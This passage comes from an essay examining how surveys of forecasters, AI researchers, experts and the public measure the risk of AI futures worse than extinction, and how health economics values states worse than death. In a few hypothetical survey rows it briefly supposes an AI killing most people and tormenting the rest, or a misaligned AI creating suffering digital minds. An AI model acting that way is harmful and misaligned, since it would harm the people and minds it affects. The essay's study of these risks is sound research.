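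The survey also asked for the combined probability of the six bad outcomes: the three kinds of extinction, the halving of the population and the two kinds of low well-being. Before 2100 the medians were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the sceptics. By this measure Rosenberg was roughly right about the concerned group, whose 20% for existential catastrophe is more than half of their 35%. The sceptics gave existential catastrophe 0.12%, less than a fiftieth of their 7.6%, so the headline question covered very little of what they thought could go badly wrong.

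The medians of 4% and 2.5% come from ten people at most, and a different ten might have given quite different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute selected the sceptics for their low extinction forecasts, as readers of its summary pointed out, and had to discard one sceptic's well-being answers because of a wording mistake. Still, the results show that careful forecasters can rank the dangers of extinction and of a bad life for survivors in opposite orders, which a question about extinction alone would not reveal.

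### The agreement over a thousand years

The best-known finding of the side survey concerns a much longer period. Participants gave the probability that at least one of the six bad outcomes would occur in each of three periods, and the probability that none would occur at all:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
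| None of the six in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The study reports totals of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, calculated by subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods gives different totals, 39% and about 40%, again because medians don't add. Either way, the groups are far closer than they are on existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as evidence that the two sides disagree more about when AI will do severe harm than about whether it will.

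The answers don't fully support that reading, because the two groups may have been agreeing about different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group put most of its probability on extinction, while the sceptics put most of theirs on low well-being. The sceptics put about four fifths of their probability after 2100, but for those years the survey asked only for the total. Their 20% for the period after 2200 could be mainly extinction, mainly misery or mainly a smaller population. It could also be mainly a future in which people in a typical country are slightly less satisfied than Ethiopians are today, since that would put well-being below 4.

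Shorter summaries of the study leave out more of this detail. The abstract lists the outcomes: major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. But in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours told a wider audience that even some sceptics see a real chance of "a catastrophe" in the next 1,000 years, which a reader would naturally take to mean mass death.

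Survey participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad, and Rosenberg conceded that the wording also covered humans choosing to defer to AI advisers. These dates are therefore weak evidence of how much anyone feared a terrible future.

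### How bad is a score below 4?

According to the question's details, the survey's "median human well-being" means the score of the median country in the World Happiness Report, though the wording suggests the well-being of the median person. The report is an annual study of how people rate their lives. When the side survey took place, the median country was Bolivia, with a score of 5.684.

Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, explain how the latest edition arrives at the scores. The polling company Gallup asks people aged 15 and over to imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst possible, and to say where they stand. There are usually about 1,000 answers per country each year, and the ranking uses three-year averages. The current figures, for 2023 to 2025, put the study's threshold in context:

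| Position | Score |
|---|---|
| Finland, the highest of 147 countries | 7.764 |
| Hungary, the median country | 5.937 |
| Average of all 147 countries, counting each once | 5.65 |
| The study's threshold | 4 |
| Ethiopia, the highest score below the threshold | 3.985 |
| Sierra Leone, the second lowest | 3.251 |
| Afghanistan, the lowest | 1.446 |

For the median to drop below 4, at least 74 of the 147 countries would have to score below 4. Thirteen already do, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The median country would have to lose almost two points, which would be a disaster. Only eight countries have lost more than one point since 2006–2010, and most of those are in or near major war zones.

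But several hundred million people live in the thirteen countries now, and hardly anyone would claim it would be better if none of them existed. The threshold marks a world where most countries are as dissatisfied as today's least satisfied ones. Many futures beyond that point would be no worse than extinction, though some would be.

A lower threshold would exclude more of the milder cases. Helliwell and colleagues calculate a score of 1.16 for Dystopia, an imaginary country with the world's worst national averages for income, social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. Afghanistan scores only slightly higher, and KabulNow's *Afghanistan Named the Saddest Country in the World Again* (2026) gives an average of 1.26 for Afghan women. If the median country fell to that level, people in half the world's countries would, on average, be about as dissatisfied with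 their lives as Afghan women are now.

Even a score of 1.26 wouldn't establish that a life is worse than none. The bottom of the ladder is the worst life that respondents can imagine for themselves, and nobody asks them at which rung, if any, they would rather not exist. That rung may differ between people, so someone at 1 may be glad to be alive while someone at 4 is not. The ladder also can't record how much worse than nonexistence a life is. A world where the median country is at 3.9 and a world where everyone is at 0 and in constant agony both count as "below 4", so the category is as open-ended at the bottom as "extremely bad" is in the AI researcher survey.

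An average hides the extremes, as in Metaculus's question about happiness after AGI. If 45% of the people in every country were at 0 and the rest at 8, each country would score 4.4 and the world would fall in the category "between 4 and 8". Ranking by country makes this worse, because China and India count no more than Malta and Belize. The bottom 73 countries could all be at 0 without bringing the median below 4, even if most of humanity lived in them.

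The survey also set no minimum duration for low well-being, so a bad decade followed by full recovery could count, whereas the headline question required a million years of collapse. Permanent misery, meanwhile, might go unmeasured, because a regime that imposed it might never let pollsters in or might make honest answers dangerous, and North Korea is already missing from the ranking.

Some of the worst futures would go into other rows of the survey. If an AI killed most people and tormented the rest, that future would go in the row for a halved population. If humanity died out and machines created minds that suffer, it would go in one of the extinction rows. If people flourished while vast numbers of animals or digital minds suffered, the outcome could count as the best on the list, with well-being above 8, because the ladder measures only human well-being. If all humans chose to live as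 digital minds, the study wouldn't count that as an existential catastrophe, but it defines humans biologically, so no row describes how well those minds would live.

The sceptics' 6.5% includes many futures that most people would prefer to extinction and leaves out some that almost everyone would consider worse, so the low well-being rows give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of outcomes worse than extinction. Of the questions covered so far, though, these rows come closest to measuring how bad survival would be, because they separate it from the number of people alive and use an existing measure.

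### What the institute's expert panel has asked since

Since summer 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Three of its 2026 survey rounds, or waves, covered topics close to this one.

Respondents in the April and May 2026 wave estimated how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%. The scale measures size without direction, so universal bliss and universal misery could both be at level 10. Respondents also judged whether AI's impact would be positive or negative, but only for the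 United States over the next 20 years, and they did not have to say how bad a negative impact might be. On that question, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive impact.

The next wave, in May and June, went back to a threshold based on deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) keeps the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, a 10% death toll. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

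Experts in this wave also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two, China and Russia, are now. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four will be. This relates to the danger the 2023 sceptics took most seriously, that people would use AI to oppress others. But the question only measures how countries are governed, and life under an authoritarian government ranges from comfortable to unbearable. China, for example, scores 6.074 on the happiness ladder, just above the median country.

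The tenth wave's questions about self-reported life satisfaction at different speeds of AI progress came closest to the 2023 threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many forecasters doubted that gains in health and income would change how satisfied people feel. The institute had planned this wave as a counterpoint to the one on risks, and it included satisfaction as a possible benefit alongside life expectancy and economic growth. The forecasters therefore considered whether AI would make people happier, without estimating the chance that it would make most of them miserable.

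## Surveys that leave the outcome open or ask about suffering

Respondents to these surveys could put numbers only on outcomes chosen in advance, so anyone who feared mass suffering had to fit that fear into a category meant for something else. Other researchers have let people write down whatever worries them or asked explicitly about suffering. None has obtained a probability for futures worse than extinction, although a survey about digital minds comes fairly close.

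### What AI researchers write in an empty box

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them at universities or research organisations, and 3,718 of them answered the open question.

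The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Only about 5.3% of those invited finished it, roughly a third of AI Impacts' rate in 2023. Unlike AI Impacts, the London team didn't pay participants.

The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. These are the three largest, followed by the four in which a very bad future could most easily appear:

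| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Members of the public or criminals using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
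| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The 3.4%, about 126 people, is the share whose answers the team put under "existential risk". The team didn't separately count those who named extinction. The category's printed example mentions extinction, but an answer saying that AI would torture humanity forever would also belong there. The AI Impacts survey merged these outcomes in the question, while the London survey's team merged them when sorting the answers. In the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, describes the group as worried about a threat to human existence, which is narrower than the category's own description.

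It is unknown whether anyone named mass suffering. No category covers it, and none of the example answers mentions it. The fuller report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), first appeared online without the individual answers, so outsiders couldn't search them for words like "suffering" or "torture".

O'Donovan and colleagues left the question open partly because they dislike how AI Impacts asks about extinction and disempowerment. They object that its survey treats AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They also object that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty and disagreement and excludes other ways of thinking about risk, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

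Some of this criticism is unfair. AI Impacts publishes the individual answers, which show plenty of disagreement, and its 2023 survey also asked about eleven other concerns. But a person who writes "5%" hasn't explained what they are afraid of, and an open-ended question gives them the chance to. O'Donovan and colleagues don't object to grouping extinction with outcomes that might be worse.

### Why silence doesn't mean zero

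Respondents to the London survey were asked for only one worry, so even if none of them mentioned mass suffering, that wouldn't show that AI researchers think it won't happen. Suppose a researcher sees a 90% chance that AI will flood elections with lies and a 4% chance that it will lead to permanent mass misery. If the elections trouble them more, they write "misinformation", and their answer doesn't include the 4% risk.

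Something like this seems to have happened with extinction. Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Yet in AI Impacts' survey less than a year earlier, at least half of a broadly similar group put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more. The two results are compatible, because people can take a 5% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening.

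Even if none of the 3,718 answers mentioned mass suffering, that would prove little about how likely researchers think it is. When none of *n* randomly chosen people has some characteristic, statisticians can usually conclude that fewer than about 3/*n* of the whole group have it. Here, that would put the share of researchers whose greatest worry is mass suffering below about 0.08%, but every researcher could still think it has a 5% chance of happening.

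Short answers can also make it hard to tell how bad a future the respondent had in mind. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about how people use AI, but Karanam notes that few respondents described specific uses. An answer such as "misuse" could refer to students cheating on essays or to a dictator enslaving a continent.

The answers also depend on what people expect AI to become. Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the same question might well get different answers now.

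### A severity scale with no place for AI suffering

A more recent survey included harm to AI systems among its risks but had no good way to measure it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

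One of the risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale described ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights. They found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a view of how important the risk was. When asked who should be responsible for dealing with the risk, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures.

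The top category of the scale also would not have separated human suffering from extinction. "Catastrophic" starts at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. The experts gave the centralisation of power an average 18% chance of reaching this level without new safeguards. But a financial crash, permanent tyranny and human extinction would all count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues wonder whether permanent authoritarian rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

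### Will digital minds have good lives?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. The 67 participants, who answered in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four reported no specific expertise.

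*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain. An AI that could do nearly every useful job didn't qualify unless it also had this capacity. The survey told participants to consider only minds that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human, which excluded huge numbers of barely sentient programs, and to ignore minds made by aliens. To check that participants understood these criteria, it asked them to pick out the digital minds from four descriptions.

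These were the median answers on whether and when digital minds will exist:

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone or anything ever create them? | 73% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. This may not have affected the timing estimates much, at least. They cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in which both AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the median date by which AI would have a 50% chance of subjective experience.

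For the welfare question, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning and created by 2040. They then considered all digital minds existing ten years later and all the welfare those minds would have had by then. They completed the statement "The collective digital mind welfare will (in expectation) be on net" using a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive).

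Of the 67 participants, 52 answered. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, slightly on the positive side, but 20% expected the total to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, happier minds might work and sell better, and minds able to modify themselves could remove their own suffering. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, give them no legal protection and design them for usefulness without regard for their feelings. Some thought training could be intensely unpleasant. The median participant expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, but a few thought most or even all of it might.

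This question has a zero point, which most of the others lack. Participants could place the experience of digital minds above or below neutral. The same distinction separates the two columns in the table of futures at the beginning.

### Why 20% isn't the probability of a bad future

The 20% is the share of participants who chose a negative number, about ten people. It isn't anyone's estimate of a probability, so multiplying it by the 40% chance of digital minds by 2040 doesn't show that experts see an 8% chance of a future in which digital minds mostly suffer. All ten might have been only slightly more inclined to expect suffering than happiness, and the optimists might each have seen a 30% chance of something dreadful.

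The phrase "in expectation" means that the answer should reflect an expected value. A participant might believe there is an 80% chance that digital minds have mildly good lives, worth +1, and a 20% chance that they have terrible ones, worth −10. The expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the answer should be negative. But the questionnaire's general instructions encouraged people who had several futures in mind to focus on the median scenario, the one in the middle of their range. Here that is the mildly good one, so the answer should be positive. The participant could therefore choose 3 or 5, depending on which instruction they followed.

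The conflict matters most for the futures that s-risk researchers worry about, which are unlikely but extremely bad. The median scenario leaves them out, but they could account for almost all of the expected value. No one knows how many participants used each method, so even the slight lean towards positive is hard to interpret.

The scale also can't show severity. "Strongly negative" is the lowest answer, so it covers both a million bored digital minds and a trillion in agony. On another question, the median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. That is equivalent to less than an eighth of the humans alive today. If that capacity grew no further, ten years of misery would fall far short of all the suffering on Earth so far, so a "strongly negative" answer needn't describe an s-risk, though it could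 describe the start of one.

The answer also doesn't show how the future as a whole compares with extinction, because the question leaves out humans and animals. The total for digital minds would be negative if they were somewhat unhappy while eight billion people flourished, but most people would much prefer that future to an empty world. The total would be positive if digital minds were content while an AI kept humanity in misery.

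A negative answer could include futures in which humans had already died out, since, as participants noted, a misaligned AI might create digital minds of its own. In their answers about timing, participants cited catastrophes, including extinction, more often than any other reason why digital minds might never exist. The survey treated extinction as an obstacle to digital minds and included no question that weighed it against the suffering of digital minds.

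### What pollsters ask the public

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked the public about AI suffering since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) presents early results from its repeated national survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The questions cover how people think sentient AIs should and will be treated, including whether the AIs will face cruelty and exploitation.

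The institute also ran a supplementary survey of 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. The items quoted in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) treat extinction and suffering differently. On extinction, people say how much they agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". On suffering, they imagine that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, develops the capacity to suffer, and say how much they agree that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and that we must respect their personhood.

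The extinction item measures perceived likelihood, though only roughly, because people might disagree about whether a 10% chance is "likely". The suffering items measure beliefs about duty, so someone could strongly agree with all three and still think that AI will never suffer, or that everyone will treat it kindly. The main survey's items on expected cruelty are closer to a forecast, but cruelty towards some AIs could occur in an otherwise excellent world, and the items don't cover how many AIs would suffer or how badly.

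The 2024 wave has the same limits. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of a nationally representative sample believed sentient AI already existed, while 38% weren't sure. Support for a ban on developing it was 66%, up from 58% in 2021. People might support a ban to spare AIs from suffering or to protect themselves from AIs, and the figure doesn't separate these motives.

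In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more risk from AI tended to care less about how AIs are treated, which is weak evidence that the second motive is common. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that those who worry most about extinction may be the least likely to think of suffering machines when a question asks about "extremely bad" outcomes.

The 2024 data also suggest that testing a new question cheaply could give misleading results. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, using its "Representative Sample" option. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for the ban was nine points lower on Prolific, and the usual adjustments for age, politics and experience with AI explained little of the difference in concern for AIs. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions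 a further wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no results.

### Personal estimates

Many people in AI safety have published a personal probability of doom, but estimates for s-risks are scarce. A search found no individual estimate with a clear definition, and no survey by a group that specialises in s-risks. Old forum threads may well contain a few estimates. Greenblatt's estimates don't separate out futures worse than extinction.

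Even if ten researchers published a number tomorrow, the definitions could matter more than the researchers' beliefs. Suppose one of them, Farid, expects the following:

- a 40% chance of a vast and mostly happy civilisation in which 1% of the digital minds are in agony
- a 3% chance of an equally vast civilisation in which nearly everyone is miserable
- a 2% chance that a small human population lives in permanent misery
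- a 55% chance of a future without suffering on any of these scales.

Farid's answer then depends on the question:

| What Farid is asked to estimate | Answer |
|---|---|
| Severe suffering far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | 43% |
| Suffering far beyond the amount one should expect anyway | 3% |
| A future with more unhappy lives than happy ones | 5% |
| Permanent misery for humans | At least 2% |

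The first row matches Sotala and Gloor's definition of s-risk, and the second matches Althaus and Gloor's. Farid's estimate falls from 43% in the first row to 3% in the second because the mostly happy civilisation contains an enormous amount of suffering, but less than the average over all the futures Farid considers possible. The last row is uncertain because Farid hasn't said whether the vast miserable civilisation includes any humans.

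Farid could truthfully publish either 43% or 3% as a personal probability of an s-risk. If Farid published 43% and a colleague published 3%, readers might think the two disagreed profoundly, even if their expectations were identical. To be comparable, the estimates would also need the same end date and the same assumptions about whether advanced AI gets built, and each researcher would have to say whose suffering counts.

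## How health surveys record states worse than death

For decades, health economists have used a single scale to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that make it more bearable. Full health is 1 on this scale, and being dead is 0. A year in full health counts as one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and a year in a state valued at 0.6 counts as 0.6 QALYs. Some states have negative values because people say they would rather be dead than live in them.

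A year at −0.5 subtracts half a QALY from a life. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009) point out in *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* that dying at 50 after a healthy life is therefore equivalent to staying healthy until 51 and then spending a year at −1, or staying healthy until 52 and then spending a year at −2. They see no theoretical reason why the scale should stop at −1, and give torture as an example of suffering that could be worse.

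Researchers disagree about how far down the scale should go. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO valuations of health states worse than dead*, mention two researchers who believe nobody can experience a state as bad as −1 and would end the scale at −0.25. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, notes that there is still no agreed lower limit and questions whether "dead" has to be the zero point.

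Much of the evidence comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Members of the public, rather than patients, usually value these states by imagining living in them and comparing them with other possible lives.

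### Trading years of life for health

The usual method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to compare living in a given state for *t* years, usually ten, and then dying, with living for *x* years in full health and then dying. The interviewer varies *x* until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If a year in full health has a value of 1 and a year in the state has a value of *v*, then *t* × *v* = *x*, so *v* = *x*/*t*. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years in the state values it at 0.6.

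In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years of healthy life they would consider equal to ten years in a given health state. This doesn't work for a state worse than death, because respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in it, and a healthy life can't be shorter than zero years. Tilling and colleagues reviewed 369 studies that used the method, many of them about patients' own health, and found that the researchers in 333 of them had assumed every state was better than being dead.

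A large British study from the early 1990s used a different question for the worst states. Respondents chose between dying immediately and living for *t* years, the first *t* − *x* in the bad state and the last *x* in full health. The bad years came first so that respondents couldn't imagine enjoying the healthy years and then ending their lives to avoid the bad ones. Dying immediately is worth 0 and a year in full health is worth 1, so if a respondent finds the two options equally good, the value *v* of a year in the bad state satisfies (*t* − *x*) × *v* + *x* × 1 = 0, which gives *v* = −*x*/(*t* − *x*).

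With *t* = 10, suppose that someone finds six years in the state followed by four healthy years no better and no worse than dying now. The value is −4/6, or about −0.67. Other answers give these values:

| Healthy years needed (*x*) | Years in the bad state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 | −4 |
| 9 | 1 | −9 |
| 9.75 | 0.25 | −39 |

For states better than death, giving up one more healthy year always lowers the value by 0.1. For states worse than death, going from eight healthy years to nine lowers it by 5, because the healthy time grows while the bad time shrinks. The lowest possible value depends on the smallest unit of time people can trade. The British study used steps of three months, so its lowest value was −9.75/0.25 = −39. Whole years would have given −9, and months −119. If a respondent wouldn't accept any time at all in the bad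 state, the implied value is minus infinity.

Values like these can dominate an average. If 39 people think a state is as good as full health and one person values it at −39, the average is 0, as if the group thought the state was no better than death. Researchers therefore compressed the negative values into the range from 0 to −1. Before this step, 32 of the 42 states in the British study had negative averages, according to Devlin and colleagues. Only about a third of the 243 states in the final set have negative values. The compressed numbers are no longer on the same scale as the positive ones, but QALY calculations still treat a rise from −0.2 to 0 as equal to a rise from 0 to 0.2.

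### Ten healthy years in advance

The lead-time version of the method avoids extreme values by giving respondents extra healthy years to trade. Respondents compare ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with *x* years in full health followed by death. The two lives are equally good when *x* = 10 + 10*v*, where *v* is the value of the bad state, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who considers five healthy years as good as the longer life values the state at −0.5. Because the time in the bad state is fixed, each healthy year given up lowers the value by 0.1, as it does for states better than death.

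The researchers who developed this version hoped to use it for all states, good and bad. But Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) report in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* that people in earlier tests gave up more years when the interviewer offered more. Many of those who answered online or in groups also seemed to rush, and suspiciously many answers were exactly zero. Janssen and colleagues therefore combined the two methods into a composite version. Everyone starts with the ordinary trade-off, and the interviewer adds the extra ten years only if the respondent gives up all of the first ten. Interviewers explain the task in person or, more recently, by video call. The composite version is now the standard method for the five-level EQ-5D.

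The composite version can't record a value below −1, which a respondent reaches at *x* = 0 by giving up all the healthy years. Someone who thinks ten healthy years would exactly make up for ten bad ones is recorded at −1. Someone who would want forty healthy years should have a value of −4 but is also recorded at −1, as is someone who would refuse the bad years even after four centuries of good health. Like "extremely bad" in the AI researcher survey, the lowest value covers everything at or below its threshold.

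In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) used the composite method with 996 people in England and asked no further questions of those who reached the floor of −1. A later experiment suggests that people who answer at the floor can have much lower values in mind. In *Modifying the composite time trade-off method*, Jakubczyk interviewed 478 students using either the standard task or one of two modified tasks that allowed values below −1. The average for the worst EQ-5D state was −0.526 with the standard task and −2.148 and −2.517 with the modified tasks. When Jakubczyk asked students in the standard group about their answers at the floor, most had a value below −1 in mind. However, the modified tasks were harder and produced more inconsistent answers.

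Statisticians can partly correct for the floor with a Tobit model, which treats −1 as "−1 or lower" and estimates the hidden values from the other answers. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to answers from 1,197 people and estimated the value of the worst health state at −0.733. The correction assumes that the hidden values follow a particular distribution, which researchers can't confirm from the answers at the floor.

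### How often people go below zero

People often rate a health state as worse than death. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation in negative composite time trade-off values* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) reanalysed a Dutch study of 983 people, in which 601 (61%) gave a negative value to at least one of the ten states they judged. Only two gave negative values to all ten.

People give negative values mostly to severe states. *Comparison of four value sets derived using different TTO and DCE approaches* covers 1,050 people who judged states from another questionnaire, the AP-7D. About 10% of their answers were below zero. Of the 75 people who judged the worst state, 37% rated it worse than death, though most preferred living in it to being dead.

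Many of the negative answers are exactly −1, the lowest value allowed. Among the students who did Jakubczyk's standard task, 25.2% of all answers were negative and 9.5% were exactly −1, so more than a third of the negative answers were at the minimum. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, which used the youth version of the questionnaire, recorded 334 negative answers, 86 of them exactly −1. Janssen and colleagues found clusters at both 0 and −1 for severe states. The worst state they tested had a mean of −0.104 and a median of exactly 0.

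An answer of 0 could mean that someone has no preference between the state and death, or that they are reluctant to call any life worse than death. An answer of −1 could be a careful judgement, but Devlin and colleagues suspect that some people who give up all their healthy years are only signalling that the state is very bad. The lowest possible score in their study was −1.5 instead of −1, because they offered 15 healthy years in advance. Even so, 16 of the 109 participants gave up all 15 to avoid the worst state.

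The average negative value hardly changes as health states get more severe, which led some researchers to conclude that people can't distinguish degrees below zero. Roudijk and colleagues show that the average can stay the same even if everyone makes these distinctions. Suppose one person values a moderate state at −0.4 and a severe one at −0.7, while another values them at 0.3 and −0.1. Both people rate the severe state lower, but the average of the negative values is −0.4 for each state, because the second person's value is negative only for the severe state, and only slightly. When Roudijk and colleagues followed the same individuals from state to state, each person's values fell with severity, and fell faster below zero than above it.

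### One state, many values

The numbers also depend on details of the method that have nothing to do with health. In *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO* (Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues, 2010), 207 people valued the worst state of the older EQ-5D, each using two of four arrangements of healthy and bad years:

| Arrangement | Lowest possible value | Share giving a positive value | Average value |
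|---|---|---|---|
| 20 healthy years, then 10 bad | −2 | 11% | −0.70 |
| 5 healthy years, then 1 bad | −5 | 11% | −1.77 |
| 10 healthy years, then 5 bad | −2 | 14% | −0.68 |
| 5 bad years, then 10 healthy | −2 | 28% | −0.30 |

These averages leave out people who gave up all their healthy years. Interviewers asked them follow-up questions with more healthy years or fewer bad ones, but between 3% and 10% of respondents, depending on the arrangement, still preferred immediate death to every option. Researchers have to assign these people a value or leave them out. When Devlin and colleagues assigned them −100 and included the follow-up answers about more healthy years, the average in the last row fell from −0.30 to −16.71.

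In the three arrangements with the healthy years first, the shares of people giving positive and negative values barely changed, while the average value ranged from −0.68 to −1.77. This suggests that people judge whether a state is worse than death more consistently than they judge how much worse it is. But the method can still affect whether they rate a state as worse than death. Putting the bad years first doubled the share of positive values, and in Jakubczyk's experiment the share of negative answers across all states rose from 25% with the standard task to about 38% and 40% with the modified ones.

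People may also not realise what their answers imply. Of those who gave the worst state a negative value in the 2010 comparison, 70% also said that it was worse than being dead. In the 2009 study, participants first ranked cards describing the states and a card for "dead", and nearly everyone put "dead" last. Many of them then made trades that implied some states were worse than being dead. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the ranking was a gut reaction, or that people were thinking of how health usually declines before death.

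Official values have shifted too. The worst state had a value of −0.594 in the British set from the 1990s. This rose to −0.285 in the 2017 set for England, and the share of states below zero fell from over a third to 5.1%. An independent review raised concerns about how some of the English interviews had gone, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, didn't adopt the new values. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) presents a replacement based on 1,200 interviews across the United Kingdom, in which the worst state has a value of −0.567. NICE has used this set since August 2026.

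Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both recent sets of values to the same 7,169 adults' descriptions of their own health. The share of adults in a state worse than death was 0.7% with the English values and 1.2% with the new British ones. The two sets come from different samples, interviews and statistical models, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. Neither percentage measures how many of these adults would rather be dead, because the values are other people's judgements of their condition.

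### From a person's health to humanity's future

In the composite method, respondents first say whether a health state is better or worse than death, then how much better or worse. A survey about AI could use the same two steps for possible futures of humanity, with extinction as the zero point. Health research suggests that the first step would be more reliable, so it would be worth including even if nobody could agree on how to measure degree.

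The sorting would have to be explicit, because people's rankings and trades can contradict each other. Someone ranking possible futures might put extinction last because it sounds final, just as participants in the 2009 study put death last. If a survey asks how bad each future would be, it needs a follow-up question for anyone who chooses the lowest answer, or it will merge the worst futures again.

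A health survey measures how bad a state is, not how likely it is. Ben estimates a 3% chance of a terrible future. A trade-off question could measure the value Ben gives that future, but not the chance that it happens.

In the health questions, respondents also decide only about their own lives, whereas extinction would end everyone's. A person who would rather die than spend ten years in extreme pain may still hesitate to say that humanity should die out to avoid it, because others might want to go on living. Even a smaller change of perspective affects the answers. In *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation from child and adult perspectives*, some people judged states for themselves and others for a child. Those judging for a child refused to give up any years in 26% of answers, compared with 19% for those judging for themselves, and they reached the floor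 of −1 slightly less often.

Most people have been in pain or felt anxious, or know someone who has trouble walking. Experience seems to affect how people value states of health, since participants in the 2009 study who had been seriously ill gave them higher values in the trade-offs. Nobody has lived under a permanent AI dictatorship or as a suffering digital mind, so respondents judging these distant futures may have to rely on whatever image the question brings to mind.

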